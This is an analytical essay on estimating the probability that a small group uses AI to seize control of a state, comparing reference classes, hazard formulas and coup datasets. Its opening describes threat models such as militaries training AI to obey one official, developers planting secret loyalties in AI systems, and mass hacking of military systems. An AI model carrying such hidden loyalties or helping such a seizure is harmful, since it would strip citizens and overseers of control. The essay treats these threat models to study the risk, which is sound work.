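# How the choice of reference class changes estimates of AI-enabled power seizure

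## What a reference class is and why this forecast depends on it

In an AI-enabled power seizure, one person or a small group takes control of one or more states by illegitimate means, using AI systems to do work that used to need many human supporters. The people best placed to try it already hold some power: a head of state, an official who commands automated weapons, the leadership of an AI company, or a foreign government that has broken into another country's military systems. The definition excludes an AI system that takes power for its own ends, because humans give the orders in an AI-enabled seizure. It also excludes a company that grows rich and influential through lawful trade.

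AI might matter here because taking over a state has always required other people's cooperation. Officers must pass on orders, soldiers obey them and civil servants keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. Even very small coups depended on this cooperation. 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* mentions the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces that small cannot defeat an army, so they win when the rest of the army stays out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion about what is happening or a belief that the plotters have popular support.

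A group with enough capable AI systems might need far less of this consent. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone running a project that large has to persuade the workers that what they are doing is at least acceptable. AI workers would not need persuading in the same way. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could lead to control of a government. A military might train its AI systems to obey a particular official rather than the law. A developer might give its AI systems a secret loyalty that carries over into later systems, including those the army buys. An attacker with a large lead in hacking might disable or take over many military systems at once. More speculatively, a group whose AI systems were far better than everyone else's at strategy and persuasion might talk others into ceding power, or build a military force in secret.

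Nobody has yet taken over a state in any of these ways, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to count something else that seems similar enough.

### Counting similar cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The base rate is the fraction of those cases in which the event occurred. Reference class forecasting uses the base rate as the estimate for the new case, or as a starting point, and sets aside the details that make the new case seem special.

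The best evidence for forecasting from a reference class comes from ordinary tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is sceptical of stretching the method, recounts some of the experiments in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the experimenters asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students correctly answered one day before the deadline, so they had the information for an accurate forecast but did not use it. In a study of Christmas shopping, planning in detail made forecasts worse. People who described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

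Suppose a new student promises to hand in an essay eight days early. Her own last three essays form one reference class. So do all the essays in her department, all the essays by students who promised to be eight days early, and everything she has ever had to finish by a date. Each class has its own average, and the same argument works equally well for each: a share *p* of the cases in this class turned out a certain way, this case belongs to the class, so the probability for this case is *p*. Statisticians and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these classes the reference class problem. Data can settle the frequency within a class once somebody has defined it, but not which class to use.

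A narrower reference class fits the case better but contains fewer past examples. The student may have written only one essay, or none, on this subject, for this teacher, in this month, which is too few to give a useful frequency. This is a mild problem for her, since most of the sensible classes will give roughly the same answer and the deadline will soon show who was right. For a power seizure, sensible classes give very different answers, and no deadline will soon show which is right. The United States, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, is a state, a rich state, an old democracy, a nuclear power and a contender for world leadership, and the record of seizures differs greatly among those groups. The class that fits best, attempts by people who command large AI workforces, has no past examples.

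### How "reference class tennis" got its name

This difficulty came up in arguments about AI long before anyone applied it to coups. In October 2005, on a mailing list for futurists, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether past cases could show when advanced AI would arrive. Both men called forecasting from similar cases the "outside view". Yudkowsky (2005) argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that no past situation was similar enough to use. He wrote that the outside view needs data close to repeated, independent draws from one distribution, and that people tend to pick their analogies after they have settled on the answer. Hanson thought this standard was far too strict. He proposed using all the times when someone predicted an event and insisted that nothing before it was similar. One could count how many of those predictions came true and how long they took,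 then refine the result with a regression on their other characteristics.

Hanson's class is clever because its cases have in common the claim that nothing is similar to them. Yudkowsky rejected it because Hanson had chosen it after the question was raised, when he could already guess what the data would look like. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source listed the cases either, so whoever compiled them would have to decide what counted, and would more easily remember failed prophecies or vindicated ones depending on the thesis they were defending. By Yudkowsky's standard, a forecaster has an outside view when they can learn from a statistical paper or an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing.

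Part of that objection is weaker for power seizures. Political scientists compiled lists of coups without AI forecasts in mind, so a forecaster who uses one of these lists doesn't decide case by case which events to include, though they still choose which list to use.

The dispute came back in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a user called taw argued that belief in a coming Singularity, a transformation of the world by self-improving AI, belongs in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil. Taw wrote that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0%. Readers could accept the low probability, find a convincing class in which such things are likely, or explain how to identify the situations where reference class forecasting fails.

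Commenters answered with their own reference classes. Several pointed out that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, so the 0% depends on leaving it out. One commenter put taw's doubts in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero too, and added "PONG", with an invitation to take the next turn in the game of Reference Class Tennis. The joke was presumably that both arguments are equally easy to make. Reference Class Tennis is a dispute in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion.

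Roko, another commenter, asked why the method works at all. He suggested that cases which share visible features tend to share hidden ones too, and that the hidden ones determine what happens. A simple boundary gives the forecaster less room to tamper with that link. His example was cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of later revival, which taw had grouped with promises of eternal life. Cryonics sits beside the alchemists' elixir if the class is actions that people believe will bring endless life, but beside heart transplants if the class is medical procedures with an accepted scientific theory behind them. Further down the thread, someone proposed that a good reference class should be "hard to vary", since with a rich enough choice of features one could settle the question by naming the class "things that are likely possible".

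Hanson used a reference class that led to the opposite conclusion from taw's. He reads history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which growth had a roughly steady doubling time until a much faster mode took over. According to figures Yudkowsky quotes from him, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson conceded that the earlier transitions are more speculative the further back one looks. He nonetheless used the series to forecast, in *Testing My Growth Model* on his blog Overcoming Bias, that within a century or so the economy will shift, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster. Both Hanson and taw claimed to be reasoning from the historical record,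 yet taw put a transformation of the world at close to impossible and Hanson expected one within a few generations.

Yudkowsky replied to both in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to pick a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. But he declined to pick one, because one of the classes will fit afterwards whatever happens, and that doesn't help anyone forecast beforehand. If AI improves itself explosively, people will compare it to the origin of life. If economic growth speeds up across the world, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

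I think his explanation of why the homework forecast is sound has held up better than the rest of the dispute, which settled little.

A student's past essays resemble the next one about as closely as they resemble one another, and much the same causes produce them all, so they are a good basis for forecasting the next. When farming is used to forecast self-improving AI, the few past cases differ greatly from one another and from the future one. The experiments on students show that people should trust their record over their plans, but not that someone who compares AI to farming should ignore other arguments. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be weak and vague.

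Hanson objected in the comments that he had argued about AI at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He also wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. In his account, outside views rely on surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views rely on internal features and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to say what the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well forecasts built on them had done. Yudkowsky proposed instead to strip the labels off the past events, list them as bare facts and see how much they still imply about the future event.

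A reference class should contain past cases that researchers can count, and those cases should resemble the event being forecast. These requirements conflict for AI-enabled power seizures. Researchers can define coups and count them, but if AI removes the need for soldiers' consent, the next attempt may belong to a different class. That class would be seizures in which AI replaces the human supporters, and it has no past cases.

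### Which methods count

People have since used the phrase "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained that people used it for extending a trend line, averaging several methods by intuition, deferring to experts or crowds, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted the other methods more than they should because counting cases has a good reputation, and he advised them to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

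The advice matters here because someone who says "a takeover of a rich democracy is very unlikely on the outside view" could be relying on a count of coups or merely on a feeling that the idea is far-fetched. Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has lower standards in that the sample can be small and the likeness loose. Some of the historical comparisons people make with AI-enabled seizure are closer to analogies, and a percentage computed from a few of them is less reliable than its precision suggests.

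### What is at stake in the choice

In its profile on extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours accepts that democracies only rarely slide all the way to dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups, but it still ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. The ranking reflects the scale of the harm and the small number of people working on it as well as the probability, and it covers power that could be concentrated through great wealth and control of information as well as through seizures. Still, the profile's case for taking power grabs seriously in strong democracies depends on the claim that AI would change how they work.

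That claim may be right. The low frequency of past coups cannot refute it, because the people who staged them had no AI workforce, and for the same reason past coups cannot confirm it. A forecaster who gives most weight to mature democracies starts near zero and needs a strong argument about AI to move far from there. One who starts from all states, or from elected leaders who outgrow their limits, needs a weaker argument to reach the same level of concern. Six classes come up often enough, or differ enough, to be worth comparing:

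- Coups in all states: soldiers or other insiders illegally try to remove the sitting executive, anywhere in the world.
- Coups in rich democracies: the same act, in countries more like those where the leading Western AI companies operate.
- Elected leaders who dismantle checks: the person who takes the power already holds office, and many of the steps are formally legal.
- Bids for hegemony: one state tries to dominate the others, as a state with a long lead in AI might.
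- Conquests by small expeditions: a few people with some advantage in weapons, tactics or allies overthrow a much larger society.
- Monopolies on powerful technologies: one actor alone holds a decisive technology for a time, and may or may not use it to take control.

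## Stating the event, the unit of analysis and the period

Historians and political scientists record these six kinds of case in different ways. A list of coups can be turned into a number of events per year, a list of bids for hegemony into the share that succeeded, and the history of a technological monopoly into the number of years it lasted. To compare them, a forecaster needs one question to which each figure converts. The standard question here is:

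> What is the probability that, within the next ten years, a small group unconstitutionally takes control of the government of one named rich democracy at the AI frontier and holds it for at least seven days?

The seven-day threshold comes from research on coups. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", though most earlier researchers used a similar one. By this definition, the plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 did not succeed. Powell and Thyne considered counting only coups that install a government of the plotters' choosing, but duration is easy to measure and nobody can reliably find out what plotters wanted.

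"Takes control" has to cover more than coups. For Powell and Thyne, a coup attempt is an open, illegal move to remove the sitting executive, made by soldiers or by other powerful people inside the state. The head of an AI company is outside the state apparatus, and a president who sends troops to close the legislature does not unseat the executive. Yet both are among the people most likely to try to take control with AI, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, also argues. The standard question therefore includes outsiders, as well as a sitting leader who illegally takes the powers of other branches, or illegally stays in office, and keeps that power for a week. An elected leader who weakens the courts and the press by formally legal steps counts only once one of the steps breaks the constitution, and people will disagree about when that happens.

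The forecaster has to name the country in advance, because a seizure in the United States is less likely than a seizure in at least one rich democracy. A ten-year period is long enough for AI to matter. Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

Holding power for a week falls far short of the outcome that concerns Forethought. Its report describes rulers who replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems, stay in power indefinitely and, if their country leads in AI, come to control the rest of the world. Lasting control and control beyond one state therefore need separate probabilities, each conditional on the previous step. A forecaster might give 2% to the seizure, 30% to its lasting for decades if it happens, and 10% to its spreading abroad if it lasts, which makes the probability of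 all three 0.06%. Two forecasters who quote 2% and 0.06% may therefore hold the same views but be estimating different events.

### Hazards, success rates and durations

A hazard is the probability that the event happens in one unit of exposure, such as one country in one year, given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard is the only direct answer to the standard question, but two other kinds of figure often appear in its place.

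The success rate per attempt measures how often people who move against a government succeed, but not how often anyone tries. In Powell and Thyne's data, 227 of 457 coup attempts succeeded, just under half. Multiplying this rate by the number of attempts per country-year gives the hazard of a successful coup. The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. If they had included another 450 genuine plots that the police broke up early, the success rate would have dropped from 50% to 25% and the attempt rate would have roughly doubled, but the hazard of a successful coup would have stayed the same.

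The other is a duration, such as how long a new regime survives or how long one country keeps a technology to itself. A duration can set the exposure. If a group could seize power only while one developer has a long lead, and such leads last two years, the hazard applies for two years, not ten. Durations also help estimate whether control would last after a seizure, but not how often seizures begin.

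### From a hazard to a ten-year probability

The simplest estimate of a hazard divides the number of events by the exposure:

*h* = events / exposure

The probability of at least one event in *T* years is then:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

The term (1 − *h*)^*T* is the probability of no seizure in *T* years. If the annual hazard *h* is 1%, the ten-year probability of a seizure is 9.6%, close to the 10% obtained by adding the annual hazards. Over a century, the formula gives 63%, whereas adding gives 100%.

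This formula applies only if the hazard is the same every year. If the hazard changes, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of getting through each year without a seizure. Suppose the hazard is 0.05% a year for five years and then, once AI systems can replace soldiers, 1% a year for the next five. The ten-year probability of a seizure is 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the second half. A forecaster who applied the hazard from the first half to all ten years would get 0.5%.

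A forecaster may also want the chance of a seizure in at least one of *N* places:

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*

For five countries with a 9.6% chance each, the formula gives about a 40% chance of at least one seizure. It assumes that every country has the same chance and that the countries are independent. Governments that buy their AI systems from the same supplier are not independent, because one secret loyalty could compromise them all. The chance of at least one seizure would be 9.6% if seizures always happened in all five countries or in none, and 48% if no two countries could have one in the same decade. Each country's own risk is not enough to determine where the chance falls in that range.

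### One record in several units

An invented record shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It covers 50 states for 50 years, or 2,500 country-years. Plotters make 50 attempts to seize power and 25 succeed, all in the same 10 states. Leaders serve four years on average, which makes 625 leader-terms. Grouping attempts that follow one another closely in the same state gives 30 episodes, 20 of which include at least one success. The 25 successes fall in 18 different calendar years.

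| Unit | Successes and exposure | Rate | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-year, all states | 25 in 2,500 | 1% a year | 9.6% for an average state |
| Leader-term | 25 in 625 | 4% a term | 9.7% with four-year terms, 5.0% with eight-year terms |
| Attempt | 25 in 50 | 50% an attempt | No answer without the attempt rate |
| Episode | 20 in 30 | 67% an episode | 7.7%, once combined with the rate of episodes |
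| World-year | 18 in 50 | 36% a year | 99% for at least one state somewhere |
| Country-year, the ten unstable states | 25 in 500 | 5% a year | 40% |
| Country-year, the other forty | 0 in 2,000 | Zero observed | Depends on how one treats the zero |

The rows all draw on the same history, and some of the gaps between them arise because the rows measure different things. A success somewhere in the world within ten years is almost certain, even if the risk in any particular state is low. The 50% is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a forecast for a country also needs an estimate of how often people try.

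In the leader-term row, terms and years give the same estimate for a state whose leaders serve four years. For a state whose leaders serve eight years, switching from years to terms halves the estimate. Choosing a unit therefore implies a claim about what causes seizures. If each new leader brings one main opportunity for a seizure, for instance because rivals move before the newcomer has won over the army, fewer leaders mean fewer opportunities. If resentment builds at the same pace whoever is in office, term length does not matter. With enough data, a researcher could test this by checking whether states with long terms had fewer seizures per year.

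*Multitudinous outside views*, a LessWrong post by a forecaster, uses share prices to illustrate how a forecaster's choice of model determines what to count. Tesla's price over the previous year was a poor guide to its next price, since the stock had risen about ninefold. But if prices follow a random walk, the useful history is how far they tend to move, and the choice between similar stocks matters less.

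Counting by episode lowers the estimate in the invented record because a state that has just had one coup often has another. Five of the 25 successes belong to an episode that already included a success. For a country that has been stable for decades, the rate at which new episodes start may be more relevant. But the analyst has to decide how many quiet years end an episode, and a different cut-off would change the rate.

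The last two rows make the largest difference. No state in the record has the average hazard of 1%, since ten states have a hazard of about 5% and the rest have had no successes. A forecaster who knows which group the named country belongs to should not use the average.

### Units that belong to AI

One could also measure exposure by the number of AI developers, the number of model generations or the amount of computing power. If the danger comes from the AI systems themselves, a year in which companies release ten powerful models might create more opportunities for a power seizure than a year in which they release one.

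In a related forecast, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He treated the effort since 1956 as a series of failed trials and compared several definitions of a trial. His central probability of success by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year was a trial, 8% when he defined trials by growth in researcher-years, and 15% when he defined them by growth in computing power. Researchers and computing power were increasing fast, so the years up to 2036 contained many more trials under those two definitions than under the calendar-year one. Part of the rise to 15% is because the computing figure also gives half its weight to a later starting date.

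Past trials are harder to count for a power seizure than for general AI, which Davidson could say people had been trying to build for decades. Forethought wrote in 2025 that all of its risk factors for AI-enabled coups depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time. If a model was too weak to help anyone seize a state, the absence of a seizure doesn't count as a failed trial, so most past model generations don't belong in the denominator. Davidson calls the equivalent choice the regime start-time, the date before which failures carry little information. If that date is late enough to exclude the weak models, almost no trials remain.

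Another problem with counting developers is that a fixed hazard per developer implies that ten developers are about ten times as dangerous as one. Forethought argues that the risk is significantly higher when a single project is far ahead, because several projects of similar strength can check one another. If so, a per-developer rate lowers the forecast as the industry becomes more concentrated, when the forecast should rise. Calendar time for one named country is a cruder unit, but it doesn't require an assumption about market structure, and it matches the standard question.

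### When the count is zero

The forty quiet states in the invented record resemble the rich democracies, which have had very few coups. Dividing zero events by 2,000 country-years gives a hazard of zero, but the absence of past seizures doesn't make one impossible. Doctors have the same difficulty estimating the risk of death from a new operation when no patient has died from it.

Their usual tool is the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember the rule when they read of complication rates of zero, and stated it for *n* above 30. The limit is the hazard per trial, *h*, that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in *n* trials. Setting (1 − *h*)^*n* equal to 0.05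 gives *h* of almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The rule of three gives a ceiling on a risk, and Quigley, Revie and Dawson warn in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* against comparing that ceiling with an ordinary rate. In one of their examples, a hospital changes how it treats sepsis and then has no preventable deaths among fifty patients, against a national rate of 1%. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 6%, so the new treatment looks as if it might be worse. Their point estimate for zero events in *n* cases, 2/(5*n*), is 0.8%. The same confusion could easily arise with coups if someone compared a ceiling for rich democracies with an average for all states and concluded that the two risks were closer than they are.

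Two older formulas also give point estimates. With *s* events in *n* trials, Laplace's rule is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the estimate from the Jeffreys prior is (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). For 2,000 country-years without an event, the four methods give:

| Method | Hazard per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Laplace | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.025% | 0.25% |
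| Quigley and colleagues | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Davidson explains the factor of two between Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior by the imaginary observations each adds to the same real record. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each, so real failures outweigh it sooner. Both start from a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is absurd for a coup in a rich democracy. Davidson thought it absurd for general AI too. For the first ten years of AI research, Laplace's rule would have given an 83% chance of success with two-year trials, 91% with yearly trials and 99% with monthly trials, though only the length of a trial differs.

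This sensitivity mostly disappears after 2,000 country-years without a seizure, when Laplace's rule gives about 0.05% a year whether one counts in months, years or decades. It returns in full for AI-specific units, where the record is short. After thirty model generations without a seizure, the rule would put the chance at about 3% for the next generation alone, and nearly all of that estimate comes from the imaginary success the rule adds to the record.

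Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a starting probability taken from similar undertakings. If that probability is 1/*N* and the forecaster adds *v* imaginary successes, the estimate after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). After 2,000 years without a seizure, a forecaster who used one imaginary success and started with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a seizure in a rich democracy would end up at 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. One who started at 1 in 10,000 would end up at 1 in 12,000, or about 0.008%. The two estimates differ by a factor of four because the forecasters started with different probabilities, which most likely came from another reference class.

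### Why country-years are not separate trials

All these calculations treat the 2,000 country-years as independent. But a state in 1976 has almost the same constitution, army and income as it had in 1975, so a second year without the event adds little evidence to the first.

Suppose one state in twenty is fragile, with a 5% annual hazard, and the rest have no risk. The average annual hazard is then 0.25%, above the ceiling set by the rule of three. If each country-year were an independent draw at that hazard, 2,000 in a row would pass without an event only 0.7% of the time, and a forecaster could reasonably reject that average. But if only fragile states are at risk, forty states would go fifty years without an event about 15% of the time, mostly because none of the forty happened to be fragile. The event-free record is therefore much weaker evidence about the average hazard than 2,000 independent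 draws would be.

For a single state, the same persistence has the opposite effect. If a state from this group has just had fifty quiet years, it is very probably not fragile, and its estimated hazard falls to about 0.02%. An old democracy's own record can therefore justify an estimate well below its class average, provided that whatever kept it safe is still there.

States also share wars, recessions and alliances. Forty rich democracies observed over the same half-century, most of them allied with one another, therefore count as fewer than forty independent cases. No standard formula gives the correct number, but a forecaster can count countries or periods instead of years and check whether the conclusion still holds.

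### What the historical rate is a prior for

A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* described a dispute over whether Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate for American women of 58, about 0.3%, and argued that the evidence could not support the 33-fold increase needed to reach a 10% chance of death. The commenter replied that the death rate was a poor starting point because most of what mattered in her case was unrelated to natural death.

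The 0.3% was fine as an estimate of natural death. The mistake was to use it as the starting point for every cause, so that the risk from other causes had to be justified as a multiple of it. If someone put her chance of dying by violence or suicide at 5%, the total would be a little over 5%, however healthy women of 58 usually are.

Past seizures of power relied on human supporters, so a rate computed from them is a prior for seizure without advanced AI, and any effect of AI has to be added to it. The standard question covers seizure by any means so that both parts can be measured on the same scale. Suppose the historical hazard is 0.05% a year and AI opens a separate route with a hazard of 0.5% a year. The ten-year probability is then 5.4%. Using Jeffreys's estimate of the historical hazard instead of Laplace's would lower that probability only to 5.1%, so the choice of how to handle zero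 counts matters little in this example.

The historical rate of coups would still be useful if AI mainly made ordinary coups easier. If AI made them ten times as likely and opened no new route to power, Laplace's estimate would imply a probability of about 5% over ten years and Jeffreys's about 2.5%, and every dispute about the historical rate would carry over in full to the forecast. AI could also help governments catch plotters early, in which case the historical rate would be too high.

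## Coups in all states

Coups are among the best-recorded ways of seizing power, so coups in all independent states form the largest reference class available for this forecast. Powell and Thyne list 245 successful coups by insiders between 1950 and October 2023. Over roughly 12,000 country-years, that is a rate of just over 2% a year, or about a 19% chance of a successful coup in an average state over ten years. This estimate depends heavily on the definition of a coup and the period chosen, and few countries have a risk close to it.

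### What the lists count

Powell and Thyne merged the overlapping entries in fourteen existing datasets into a list of 1,259 alleged coups. They checked these against newspapers and other records and rejected almost two-thirds. For 171, they found no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, nobody had openly moved against the leader, and 153 were attacks by rebels with no help from inside the government. They also removed 52 self-coups, in which the sitting leader takes extra power, and smaller numbers of protests, legal removals, assassinations and foreign invasions.

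They do count coup attempts by civilians who hold government posts. In 1962 Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, attempted a coup and failed because he couldn't win over the army. A list restricted to attempts by soldiers would leave him out. It would also make coups look more successful than they are, because civilians often start a coup and the army then decides whether it works.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a much longer list. Version 2.2.2 contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. It includes coups by dissidents and self-coups, which it calls "auto-coups". According to the Cline Center's version history, the January 2025 update added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

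The two lists also differ on the United States. The Cline Center classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* (2022) used Powell and Thyne's data to report that Myanmar's coup of February 2021 was the only attempt outside Africa since 2016, so those data left out the storming of the Capitol.

Conspiracies and failed attempts don't affect the hazard of a successful coup, but the Cline Center also records nearly twice as many successes. Its 472 realized coups imply a hazard of about 3.7% a year, or 31% over ten years. Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, gives a lower hazard. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that coups made up more than half of about 145 irregular exits from office in Archigos between 1945 and 2015. That implies between 0.7% and 1.4% a year, or 7% to 13% over ten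 years.

A third list of coups, Colpus, helps distinguish types of takeover. Chin, Carter and Wright designed it to record who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime (*The Varieties of Coups D'état*, 2021). Timoneda, a political scientist, finds using Colpus that nearly three-quarters of coup attempts happen in dictatorships.

Many coups in dictatorships are reshuffles, in which one member of the regime replaces another as ruler and the regime stays in place. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) lists 78 successful coups in autocracies from 1970 to 2006 and classes 40 of them as reshuffles, including the removal of the Greek ruler Georgios Papadopoulos in 1973. If three-quarters of successful coups take place in dictatorships and half of those are reshuffles, then reshuffles account for over a third of the all-states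 hazard. Without them the hazard would fall to about 1.3% a year. A forecaster interested in democracies has a good reason to leave them out, because they occur only within autocratic regimes.

The same appendix shows how much judgement goes into classifying single cases. It drops the 1979 overthrow of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic, which Powell and Thyne had counted, because French paratroopers carried it out on behalf of David Dacko, a former president who had already broken with the regime. It also replaces the seven-day threshold with a weaker test, under which a coup succeeds if the leader loses power during the event, so a coup that collapsed after three days could count as a success.

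Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their compilers borrowed from one another. Powell and Thyne's fourteen sources included a list from the Center for Systemic Peace, a research group. In 2011 the group checked its list against theirs and added some cases, according to its *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015). The Cline Center started from the group's list and others, later added Powell and Thyne's, and took 47 more events from Colpus in February 2026. If a newspaper missed or misreported a coup in the 1950s, the error could easily have spread to all the lists.

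### How the period changes the hazard

Coups were far more common during the Cold War than they are now. Powell and Thyne count 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, when there were only about 120 independent states, so roughly one government in ten fell to a coup in each of those years. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, half of them successful. With about 150 states, the average state had a 4% chance of a successful coup each year, or 34% over a decade.

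The table below compares longer periods. The African figures come from a table by decade in VOA's *By The Numbers*, which draws on Powell and Thyne's data. The country-years are approximate.

| Region and period | Successful coups | Country-years | Hazard per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1950 to 2010 | 227 | 9,300 | 2.4% | 22% |
| World, 2011 to October 2023 | 18 | 2,500 | 0.7% | 7% |
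| World, 2020 to 2024 | 10 | 980 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Africa, 1950 to 1989 | 68 | 1,400 | 4.9% | 39% |
| Africa, 1990 to 2019 | 32 | 1,600 | 2.0% | 18% |
| Africa, 2020 to October 2023 | 9 | 200 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Africa, 2020 to 2024 | 9 | 270 | 3.3% | 29% |

The count of 18 successes since 2011 is the 2023 total minus the 2011 total, so corrections to earlier years may have shifted it slightly. The 10 successes since 2020 are the nine in Africa and the one in Myanmar.

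A forecaster who uses worldwide data since 1950 gets 19%, and one who uses worldwide data since 2011 gets 7%. With 245 events, random variation matters much less than the choice of period. If coups were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the overall hazard would be only about 1.8% to 2.3% a year. That interval shows how precisely the data estimate the average for 1950 to 2023, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether to use data from the 1960s in a forecast for the 2030s.

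Powell told VOA that during the Cold War other governments treated whoever controlled the capital as legitimate, but have been far less tolerant of coups since, especially after 2000. Someone who thinks this change explains the decline in coups should leave out Cold War cases, unless they expect foreign governments to become tolerant again. In 2023 Powell expected more coups in the coming years than people had become used to, because the underlying causes were getting worse.

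The last two rows of the table differ only in when the count stops. VOA published its figures during a wave of coups, shortly after soldiers took power in Niger and Gabon, and stopping the count there gives Africa a rate of 4.5% a year. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives the same worldwide total, 245, for 1950 to 2024, so there seem to have been no more successful coups in the following fifteen months. Including those months lowers the African rate to 3.3%. People tend to look up the frequency of coups just after several have happened, which biases recent rates upwards. The African rate for 2020 to 2024 is also based on only nine coups, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 1.5% to 6.3% a year, and includes the rate for the previous thirty years.

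The evidence that coups have become more successful is similarly weak. Powell and Thyne noted that 12 of the 18 attempts after 2003 had succeeded, and VOA noted that 9 of 14 African attempts succeeded from 2020 to 2023. If every attempt had an even chance of success, success rates at least that high would occur about 12% and 21% of the time, respectively. Worldwide, 18 of the 35 attempts since 2011 succeeded, about the usual half. The hazard fell because people attempted fewer coups.

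The list is still changing. On 29 August 2026 soldiers tried to overthrow the military government of Niger and failed. Powell added the attempt to the data the same day and announced that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to "substantial revisions". Any hazard based on the earlier totals is therefore provisional. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* reports a recent successful coup in Madagascar, where an elite military unit took power in October 2025.

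### Few countries have the average risk

Most countries have never had a successful coup. Using the Center for Systemic Peace's list, the Pew Research Center (2017) counted 77 countries with at least one since the Second World War, including some that no longer exist. Thailand had ten, and Bolivia and Syria had eight each.

Successful coups are also concentrated within Africa. VOA's country totals put 57 of the continent's 109 successful coups in ten of its 54 states. Those ten had a hazard of about 9% a year, while the other 44 averaged about 2%, and 17 of those 44 had no successful coup. The 9% is partly a result of picking out the worst-affected countries afterwards. Nigeria is one of the ten, with six successful coups, but it has transferred power through elections since 1999, so 9% a year would be too high a forecast for its next decade. Still, if all 54 states had shared the same risk,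 each would have had about two successful coups on average, and Burkina Faso would have been very unlikely to have nine.

One coup also makes another more likely. Powell describes a "coup trap" in which a coup upsets the balance within the army and prompts rivals to try their own. Mali had no attempts for twenty years and then four in a decade. Burkina Faso's nine successes came in 1966, 1974, 1980, 1982, 1983, 1987, 2014 and twice in 2022. Counting successive coups less than five years apart as one episode gives five episodes instead of nine.

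Niger's failed coup of August 2026 fits the pattern. General Abdourahamane Tchiani had taken power in 2023, saying that the elected president had failed to defeat jihadist insurgents. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the violence then got worse under Tchiani. Junior officers bore the burden of the war with little say in how the army fought it, and some of the soldiers who turned on him came from the units with the heaviest losses. This sequence does not apply to a country that is at peace and has no history of coups.

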